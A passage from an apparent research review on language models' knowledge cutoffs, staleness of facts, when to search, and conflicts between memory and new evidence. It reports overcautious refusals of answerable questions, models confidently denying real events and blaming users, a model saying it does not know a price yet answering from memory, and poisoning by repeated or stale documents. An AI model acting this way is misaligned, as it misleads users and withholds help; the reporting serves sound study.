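Newer models can also know things from after their stated cutoff. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and US economies and markets for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To each model's monthly accuracy they fitted a curve that starts flat, falls in a straight line and then stays flat at a lower level. They took the first month at the lower level as the end of the model's knowledge. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, this was the same month as the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol it was June 2026, though their stated cutoffs were 30 April and 16 February respectively.

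The GPT-6 Astra result is fairly secure, since 97% of repeated estimates from resampled questions put the boundary in June. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only 33% of estimates gave June, and most of the others fell between March and May. Because the boundary is the first month of low accuracy, the extra knowledge probably ends in May. It also fades gradually, as GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025, well before its stated cutoff. Harder questions don't explain the decline, because GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 points between the first and last four months of its test period, while older Qwen models lost only about 4 points on the same questions.

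A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different kinds of facts. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge ended in March 2026 for the path of market prices, June for news about industries, and August for economic data and policy. Studies can also disagree about the same model. Jia placed Claude Haiku 4.5's effective cutoff four months before the official date of February 2025, while Li and colleagues placed it in February 2025, with a plausible range from July 2024 to April 2025.

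### Cutoff dates in forecasting tests

A stated cutoff that is too late can lead users to overestimate how much a model knows. Researchers who test forecasting often run a backtest, which asks a model to "predict" events that have already happened, so that they don't have to wait for new ones. If the stated cutoff is too early, the model may have seen some of the outcomes in training, in which case the test measures memory rather than forecasting ability.

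*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has seen no later data. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and some dates cover only the initial training text, not conversations collected later for fine-tuning. The researchers asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it named the correct date, 15 November. This shows that a model's refusal can depend on the cutoff given in the prompt. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o was trained on later data, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the day.

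Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. The release date is a firm limit on the model's knowledge as long as nobody updates the weights or the prompt. One reported system prompt for Claude included the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, although the model's cutoff was before the election. Using only events after the release also leaves fewer to test, especially when a new model soon replaces the old one.

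However, remembering outcomes doesn't always help a model forecast them. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. It was right, within a small margin, for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published later. But when they gave it earlier financial data and asked it to forecast the same earnings, its errors didn't grow significantly more after that point than an older model's did.

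### What models claim to know

The most direct comparison between what models know and what they claim to know also comes from work on backtesting. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover monthly figures for twelve economic series, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The researchers scored answers against the figures published at the time, so later revisions don't affect the results.

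They turned each fact into four multiple-choice questions. For US inflation in June 2023, the plain question offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The "recall" version has eight options because it offers each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission that it is a guess. The "predict" version does the same for a prediction, and the last version adds an instruction to answer as of a past date. A single choice gives both the model's answer and its claim about that answer.

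A model could do well on some of these questions without remembering the relevant month. Inflation, for example, often stays close to the previous month's figure. The researchers therefore excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer. "Unchanged" is also the right answer for 78% of the interest-rate questions, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight when averaging accuracy. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing gives about 27% accuracy.

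| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Claims to know, all facts | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

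GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all facts. Comparing these percentages somewhat overstates the gap, because they cover different sets of facts. The paper's figures by period imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which is about 31 points below its accuracy on them.

All four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5 was right on 75% of the facts from before its effective cutoff that it said it did not know, so its "I do not know" is a poor guide to what it can answer.

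The format may explain part of this. A model may recognize a share price among four options even if it can't produce the price from memory, and it may answer "I know this value" only when it is almost certain. If so, GPT-5's denials are cautious rather than false. They still matter for a backtest, because a researcher who keeps only the questions whose answers the model denies knowing will keep many that it can answer.

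To date the end of a model's knowledge, the researchers took its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, $B$, and the accuracy from guessing, $C$, and set a threshold halfway between them:

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C).$$

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above $T$. Its claims to knowledge end in the last quarter for which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half the 2015–2020 level.

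GPT-5's knowledge and claims end in the same quarter, so its underclaiming is about facts from before its cutoff. It claimed not to know nearly all the later facts, and its accuracy on them was only 33%. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and lowering the thresholds still left a gap of six or seven quarters. The same change widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so the one-quarter figure is less certain.

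Llama's late claims may reflect real knowledge of the period, though not of its exchange rates. In *LLMLagBench*, its knowledge of news events first dropped in February 2023, in the same quarter in which its claims end in FinDendro. If Llama knows a lot about 2022 but not that year's monthly exchange rates, it may be mistaking familiarity with the period for knowledge of a particular figure.

The same model can overestimate its knowledge of one kind of fact and underestimate its knowledge of another. Llama claimed to know 53% of the economic figures but got 32% right, while for share prices it got considerably more right than it claimed to know. GPT-5 claimed to know 5% of share prices but got 59% right. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of all facts and answered 36% to 37% of the controlled ones correctly.

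FinDendro tests memory of fixed past facts, such as the first published value of inflation for June 2023. Other facts change, such as who is governor. For these, overclaiming is probably the more harmful error, because the model gives an outdated answer without a warning. Underclaiming mostly leads to unnecessary searches and refusals.

### Telling a model to answer from the past

Researchers sometimes try to hide later knowledge by giving the model a past date. In the last version of each FinDendro question, Qian and colleagues set the date to the end of the month before the one it covered. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with accuracy steady at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

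The fall in claims is partly a result of the prompt, since someone answering in December 2020 couldn't know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021. GPT-5 wrote that it didn't know the price, then "predicted" exactly 55.51 dollars. The date changed how the model described its answer but didn't stop it from using what it had learned. Jia cites a similar result from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), in which models told to ignore later knowledge still showed a 52% performance gap compared with models that lacked it.

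### Knowledge claims in newer models

Li and colleagues ran a related test on newer models with 1,800 questions about January to September 2026. In one version the model had to choose one of four answers, and in the other it could also choose "I don't know". If a model answers correctly when it knows the answer and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy in the first version is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, where $k$ is the share of questions it knows the answer to. Solving for $k$ gives the rough estimates in the third column.

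| Model | Correct when it must answer | Estimated share known | Share it chose to answer | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 38% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 22% | 12.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 17% | 15.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 14% | 17.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 17% | 36.3% | 52.2% |

These estimates are probably a little high, because a model that can rule out one or two options will beat random guessing without knowing the answer. Even so, GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" for most of the questions it could probably have answered. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same developer, answered about twice as many questions as it seems to have known the answers to.

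The same words therefore mean different things from the two models. Assuming each model would give the same answers in both versions to the questions it chose to answer, GPT-6 Astra would get about 52% right on the questions it declined, and GPT-5.6 Terra would get about 30%, which is not much better than guessing. When they choose to answer, GPT-6 Astra is almost always right and GPT-5.6 Terra is wrong nearly half the time.

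## Can a model tell which facts are likely to have changed, and when to look one up?

A model may have learned correctly who governed Pennsylvania when its training data ended and still give the wrong name today. To judge its answer, it needs to estimate both how likely the answer was to be right at the cutoff and how likely the fact is to have stayed the same since then.

Write $c$ for the probability that the answer was right at the cutoff, and $s(t)$ for the probability that a fact true at the cutoff is still true $t$ years later. The probability that the answer is true now is then about

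$$p \approx c \times s(t).$$

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines a fact's staleness as $1 - s(t)$, the probability that it is outdated now, given that it was true at the training cutoff.

Suppose people hold a certain office for four years on average, and a change is equally likely at every moment, however long the current holder has served. The office then changes hands at a rate of 1/4 per year, and the chance of no change falls exponentially:

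$$s(t) = e^{-t/4}.$$

After two years, $s(2) = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. If the model was 95% likely to be right at the cutoff, the probability that its answer is true now is about $0.95 \times 0.61 \approx 0.58$. For a fact that lasts a hundred years on average, the probability would be about 0.93.

The formula leaves out answers that were wrong at the cutoff and have since become true, such as the name of a candidate who won a later election, and facts that change and then change back. Both cases are usually rare. A bigger problem is that $s(t)$ should describe the facts this model gets right, which may last longer than average because stable facts appear more often in the training text.

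The constant rate also describes many offices poorly. When every term lasts exactly four years, $s(2)$ is 0.50 if we don't know when the current term began, but close to 1 if we know it began just before the cutoff. So a good estimate requires both the average length of a term and the date the current holder took office.

Researchers who work with databases of dated events already use exponential decay. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, give each fact a half-life and delete it when its estimated validity falls below a threshold. This improved the predictions of five forecasting methods on three datasets, by anything from 0.01 to 3.7 points on the main score. They set the half-life at half the average time between updates, which would be two years for the office above. With a constant rate, the half-life is actually $4 \ln 2$, or about 2.8 years, so their rule discards facts somewhat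 early. (Stored notes can decay in the same way: a system in *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) learned a shelf life of 4 days for blood pressure readings and 3,847 days for a genetic mutation.)

### Learning which facts change

A language model has to learn how long facts tend to last from the many examples of change in its training text. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model can do this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", each tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. The answer is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

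The researchers trained versions of T5, an older Google model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on the articles without dates and another on the same articles with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each piece of text. The version without dates tended to mix up periods and name whoever appeared most in the news. It named Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York in 2016, while the dated version correctly named Bill de Blasio.

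The dated model scored 22.2 on questions about 2019 and 2020, and the undated model scored 19.8, where a higher score means more overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. But neither model could predict the facts that had changed after 2018. The dated model did better only because it was more likely to repeat an answer that was still true.

The model's confidence was more useful. The researchers took questions it had answered correctly for 2018, then moved the year in the prompt forward to 2029. Its confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for facts with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one. Some of those changes happened in 2019 or 2020, after the training data ended, so the model may also have learned which kinds of facts change.

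In a smaller test with 86 questions, the dated model became more uncertain about the future location of events that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game. Its uncertainty about things like the location of the Space Needle stayed about the same until 2022, then grew too. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote the questions by hand and uncertainty also depends on how many places could be the answer.

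### Predicting how long a fact lasts

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a separate model to predict how long a fact will stay true. It reads a statement and assigns probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. The training examples came from a database of dated facts and from news stories that mention a length of time, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. For real search questions, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a program that always predicted the average duration.

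They then used these predictions to lower the confidence of two question-answering systems. If $m$ is the time since training and $P(d)$ is the predicted probability of duration $d$, the new confidence is

$$c_m = c \sum_{d \geq m} P(d).$$

This is the survival formula, with $s(m)$ taken from the predicted durations. But it uses the fact's total duration rather than the time left at the cutoff, so for an office with fixed four-year terms it would give $s(2) = 1$ instead of 0.50.

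The test used 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. One system, T5, answered from memory, and the other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When graded against the 2021 answer key instead of the 2018 one, T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% and DPR's from 37.9% to 17.1%. The last column below shows accuracy on the 2021 key for answers above a confidence threshold that had given 55% accuracy on the 2018 key.

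| System and adjustment | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no adjustment | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2% |
| T5, same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 30.5% |
| T5, predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3% |
| T5, told which answers had changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 47.8% |
| DPR, no adjustment | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4% |
| DPR, same reduction for every answer | 0.259 | 0.627 | 25.6% |
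| DPR, predicted duration | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5% |
| DPR, told which answers had changed | 0.172 | 0.708 | 38.7% |

Using predicted durations cut calibration error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, a little less than the 50–60% given in the paper's introduction. Lowering every confidence by the same amount achieved 63% of that improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR, although the researchers needed the duration model to decide how large the reduction should be. The ranking of T5's answers didn't improve. The method therefore helps users identify outdated answers much less than the drop in calibration error suggests.

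The duration model was more helpful for deciding when to search. The researchers let T5 answer first, and looked the question up in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia only if the duration model estimated at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed. This gave 20.5% accuracy with lookups on 45.7% of questions, compared with 19.6% accuracy from looking up every question. The difference in accuracy is only about three questions, but the system did at least as well with fewer than half the lookups.

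On the same questions, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. It avoided most outdated answers but also refused most questions it could have answered.

### Later tests of the same ability

More recent models can often identify questions whose answers change over time. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists mark each answer as stable or changeable. The researchers then gave 12 models ten examples and had them label new questions the same way. Random guessing gets an F1 score of 0.64. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 0.88, GPT-4.1 got 0.81, and one version of Phi-3 got 0.37. A small classifier trained for the task reached 0.91.

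The classifier had trouble with superlatives. It treated "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as stable and "What is the oldest currency?" as changeable. It also needed facts that a question doesn't contain, such as whether an author is still alive and could publish another book.

Perplexity and entropy were poor substitutes for asking the model directly, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 with the linguists' labels. This fits the earlier finding that confidence signals barely identify facts that have changed.

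Knowing that an answer can change isn't enough to work out $s(t)$, because a share price and the number of teams in a football league get the same label despite changing at very different rates. The label also did little to help predict which answers were wrong. When Pletenev and colleagues added the classifier's output to existing uncertainty measures for a small Llama model, the best AUROC on each of six question sets changed by −0.02 to +0.03. The answer keys for these sets are several years old, so some outdated answers may have been marked correct, hiding part of the benefit.

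The internal signal that Elbadry and colleagues' trained classifier found is stronger, but the models don't seem to use it. When the researchers removed that signal from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. In another test, they asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' training cutoffs. The classifier gave the older model a higher score for "changed" in at least 97.5% of comparisons. A model can't store news of an election held after its training, so the classifier must use indirect clues. One clue could be that the question mentions a year later than any in the older model's training text.

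### When past stability misleads

Any estimate based on how long facts have lasted can fail when the world starts to change faster. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. If all we know about something is that it has lasted $T$ years, a simple estimate of the chance that it will last another $t$ years is

$$s(t) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

In June 2026, this gave a 99.7% chance that the hypothesis would still be open six months later. But in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In December, a model with a June cutoff would have wrongly judged "open" a safe answer.

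One such failure doesn't prove that the estimate was badly calibrated, since three in a thousand claims made with 99.7% confidence should be wrong. But these failures can be correlated. The problem went unsolved for 167 years when only humans were working on it, which is weak evidence of how long it would stay unsolved once AI was used. If AI makes mathematics much faster, the chance of a solution rises for many old problems at once, and a model whose training ended before the acceleration will be overconfident that each one is still unsolved.

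Zhang and Choi mention a milder case, in which the title of world's tallest building passes to a new building more often as technology advances. The average time that past buildings held the title is therefore too long an estimate for the current one. A model can improve the estimate by using how often similar facts changed recently, but its training data only includes changes up to its cutoff.

### When a search is worth its cost

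Once a model has an estimate of $p$, the decision to search depends on what an error would cost. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong answer and $k$ the cost of a search, including the delay. If a search always finds the right answer, the model should search when

$$(1-p)\,L > k.$$

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and a search has a loss of 1. At the training cutoff, the model's answer about the office-holder is correct with probability $p = 0.95$, so the expected loss from answering is 0.5 and the model should answer. Two years later, $p = 0.58$ and the expected loss is 4.2, so it should search. A model using only its original confidence would skip that search.

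With these values, the model should search whenever $p$ is below 0.9. For the office-holder, $p$ falls to 0.9 about two and a half months after the cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two months after its cutoff, so a model like it should look up such facts for nearly all the time it is in use. For the Riemann hypothesis, the model should have searched only if an error was more than 300 times as bad as a search.

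Searches don't always find the right answer. If a search leads to a correct answer with probability $q$, it is worth making only when $(q-p)L > k$. With $q = 0.95$ and the same $L$ and $k$, the threshold for $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often searching helps by asking models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, with and without web search. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the answers that were poor or only moderately good without it, but made 32% of the good answers worse.

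GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the items and scored 0.85. Taking the better of its answers with and without search for each item would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of the items. So GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong items. The 0.94 is probably too high, because the model's answers vary from run to run and another model graded them, so picking the better of two noisy scores produces some improvement by luck.

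Small classifiers that used the open models' internal activations usually predicted when a model needed help better than the model itself did. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

A model can also search and still get the answer wrong. In one example from *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a chatbot searched once, opened none of the pages and endorsed a claim that was five months out of date. The newest source isn't always the right one either, since a question about a past date needs the version of the law in force on that date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that web search often helped models answer questions about statutes, but worked much better for recent questions than for older ones about the law before an amendment.

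### Do models weigh the cost?

Models don't follow this kind of rule well on their own, even when the prompt includes the numbers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned one point, and the model could use an expert's answer instead of its own in exchange for a deduction. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored lower than a wrong answer from the model. The models still asked for help in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

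The models requested help more often when they were less confident, but the quality of the help hardly affected how often they requested it. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points when help was free, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6 points. The models could read the numbers and identify the larger of two, but they had difficulty combining them. Given the accuracies and costs, they picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time.

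The researchers got better results when a simple program, instead of the model, compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. In a test with 2,000 trivia questions and eight models, the program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A version that used each model's average accuracy and ignored its confidence in the particular question did just as well, so the gain came from doing the arithmetic correctly rather than from identifying doubtful answers.

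This matters for outdated facts because a program can do the same arithmetic with $c$, $s(t)$ and the date. Even a rough survival rate for each type of fact could be useful. But none of the questions in this study were about facts that had changed, so how much it would help is unknown.

### Confidence before and after answering

A system can save time by deciding to search before the model writes an answer, but the model may judge itself better once it has an answer to look at. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared models' self-assessments before and after answering. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving a problem, attempted it, then estimated the chance that their answer was correct.

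| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |

Answering first made Claude much better at judging its own answers in mathematics, where working through a problem can show how hard it is. On the 750 trivia questions, the gains were small and within the margin of error. On 201 questions about local news in the Indian state of Maharashtra, confidence before answering was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.521 and 0.558), and confidence afterwards was not much better (0.579 and 0.616).

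Measuring the model's confidence after it answers therefore adds little to measuring it beforehand, and confidence beforehand is too weak a signal to use alone for deciding when to search. These questions had fixed answers, so the problem is probably worse for facts that change. An answer can still help by giving the model something specific to check. Once it has written "Tom Wolf", it can check when Wolf took office and how long governors serve. Zhang and Choi's search trigger used T5's first answer in a similar way.

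### Why chatbots with search often don't use it

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Its training data ended in September 2024, but it also had a search tool. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly.

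The model's knowledge probably didn't change in two days, so the system probably searched only the second time. Searches use computing power and slow down the reply, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need a search. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity, an AI search company, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may therefore have used less computing power on it.

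Some of these systems seem to consider whether an answer can change. When Pletenev and colleagues gave GPT-4o 400 questions through its website, its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 to 0.77 with measures of whether the answer could change, but at most 0.36 with measures of uncertainty.

The Maduro question would be difficult even for a system that estimated durations well, because presidents rarely leave office this way. But the question itself was evidence. Suppose the chance of a capture since the cutoff was 1%, and people are 200 times as likely to ask about one if it has happened. After someone asks, the probability that it happened is

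$$\frac{0.01 \times 200}{0.01 \times 200 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.67.$$

The answer "that didn't happen" then has only a 33% chance of being true, so given the trade-off above, the system should search. Perplexity's chatbot instead told the user that the story probably came from misinformation or a hypothetical scenario.

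## When new evidence contradicts memory, which does the model believe?

Evidence from a search or a user only helps if the model accepts it. On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024, the last year in its training data. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. The model replied that he was trying to trick it and listed supposed signs that the evidence was AI-generated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

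When ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, it had a search tool but apparently didn't use it. It blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that Anthropic's and Google's chatbots got the news right. The Columbia Journalism Review warns that such confident denials can persuade users that somebody has misled them.

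ChatGPT's only evidence was the wording of a question, while Gemini had many documents and rejected them all.

A model can still doubt that recent events are real after searching for them. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its written reasoning said the 2026 news items looked like "alternate reality or satire". The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of wasted effort. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, describes the model treating a newsletter about recent AI news as fiction, partly because the correct date, given in the system prompt, seemed to be in the future. This may be because most of its training text about late 2025 was forecasts and stories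 written before 2025.

### How much evidence should be enough?

Suppose a report $R$ says that a surprising event $E$ has happened. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the event is real after the report:

$$\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(\text{not } E \mid R)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(R \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds that the event is real, before the report. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the event is real than if it isn't.

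Suppose a model puts the odds of an event at 1 to 1,000, then reads a report that is 100 times more likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. The odds rise to 1 to 10, or about 9%, so the model should still doubt the event. A second, independent report of the same quality raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

The second report counts this much only if its source checked the event independently. If it copied the first report, it would look the same whether or not the event was real, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 10.

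A suspicion that someone forged all the documents removes the independence in the same way. Let $f$ be the probability that the whole set is forged, and suppose that a forger would produce the same documents whether or not the event is real. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that genuine sources always report a real event and each has a 1% chance of reporting a false one. The likelihood ratio of $n$ reports together is then

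$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f) \times 0.01^n}.$$

The table shows the resulting probability that the event is real, starting from prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

| Number of reports | No suspicion of forgery | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 9% |

As reports accumulate, the ratio rises toward a limit of $1/f$. If the probability of forgery is 1%, even a thousand articles can't raise the event's probability above about 9%. The documents can make the event more likely than not only if a wholesale forgery was initially less likely than the event. This would explain why more screenshots didn't help Karpathy.

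Some suspicion is reasonable, since people do test models with invented scenarios and forgeries often accompany real news. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that many viral pictures of the capture were fake, even though the capture was real. A fake picture can't support the claim that an event happened, but it is hardly a reason to doubt the event, because forgers make pictures of real events too.

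How suspicious a model should be also depends on where the documents come from. Forging a screenshot takes a minute, while forging thousands of web pages that agree in their details is much harder. A search tool also returns pages the user didn't pick. Turning on search was therefore a much better test than showing Gemini another screenshot. But if a model also suspects the search results, nothing it reads can correct it.

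### Why surprises become more likely with time

The prior odds of a surprising event should grow with the time since training. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given month. One month after the training data end, the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000. ChatGPT's training data ended about 15 months before Maduro's capture, and over 15 months the probability is

$$1 - 0.999^{15} \approx 1.5\%.$$

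The prior odds are then about 1 to 66. The same single report now raises the probability to about 60% instead of 9%.

There are also many possible surprises. If each of 1,000 unlikely events has a 1.5% chance of happening in that time, about 15 will have happened. A model should therefore expect some of its search results to look strange. One reply to *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests teaching models in training that the news will surprise them about as much as it would someone who had spent months in a cave.

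Karpathy's claim that it was 2025 shouldn't have needed much evidence. People can only use a finished model after its training data end, and developers usually take months to release one. So for a model with training data through 2024, a date in 2025 was more likely than one in 2024 even before Karpathy showed it any documents.

### Too stubborn and too credulous

Researchers study knowledge conflict by giving a model a prompt with a passage that contradicts its memory and checking which answer it gives. Early studies seemed to disagree, with some finding that models answered from memory and others that they followed a convincing passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) showed that the result depends heavily on what the prompt asks the model to do.

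The researchers first asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the beliefs it stated consistently. They then paired each belief with a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party.

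GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, sometimes relied on its memory when told to use the passage, and on the passage when told to use its memory. When the prompt told it to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. When the prompt told it to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible but conflicting one. Conflict made little difference in a task that only required copying a sentence from the passage. Varying how strongly the prompt worded the instruction changed the overall scores but not the pattern.

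These scores measure whether the model used the intended source, not whether its answer was true. The questions had more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible passage usually supported a different acceptable one. So GPT-5.2's low score in the memory task shows that telling the model to ignore a document doesn't stop the document from changing its answer, but it doesn't show that the model accepted a falsehood two times out of three.

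To make the passages more persuasive, the researchers also added an explanation of why each passage differed from the model's belief. This made models rely on the passages more, but repeating a passage until it was equally long worked about as well or better. By the odds calculation, a copy adds no evidence, so repetition should not have increased the models' reliance on the passage. Someone could exploit this to plant a false update by posting the same text on many pages.

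A false claim can change a model's answer even if it is short and not well argued. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. They added short assertions to the prompt, credited to a user or a document. When a model's own answer was wrong and the assertion was right, the models switched to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. But when a model's own answer was right and the assertion was wrong, they kept the right answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

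Most of the models accepted corrections but were poor at telling them from errors. They resisted wrong claims from users somewhat more than wrong claims from documents, and post-training increased this preference for documents. Fine-tuning on examples with varied combinations of right and wrong sources made the models much better at telling corrections from errors.

The right answers in this study never change, so a model that has learned one shouldn't abandon it. A claim that a governor has left office is harder to judge, because the model's memory could have been correct at training and become outdated since. Most conflict experiments ignore this difference. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), for example, treats facts such as a country's capital as fixed. In that study, the wording of the conflict also strongly affected which answer the models gave, so a percentage from a single prompt isn't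 a stable measure of how easily a model accepts contradicting claims.

As the evolveQA results suggested, a model can also hold the newer fact in memory and still give the outdated one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found such cases in four open models, at rates from about 4% to 10%. A document with the new fact may then only need to make the model favor the newer of two answers it already stores. Knowledge editing, which changes the stored answer, may also affect which one the model favors.

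### Documents that used to be true

Some documents mislead because they are out of date. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but official guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed such advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, added one outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong.

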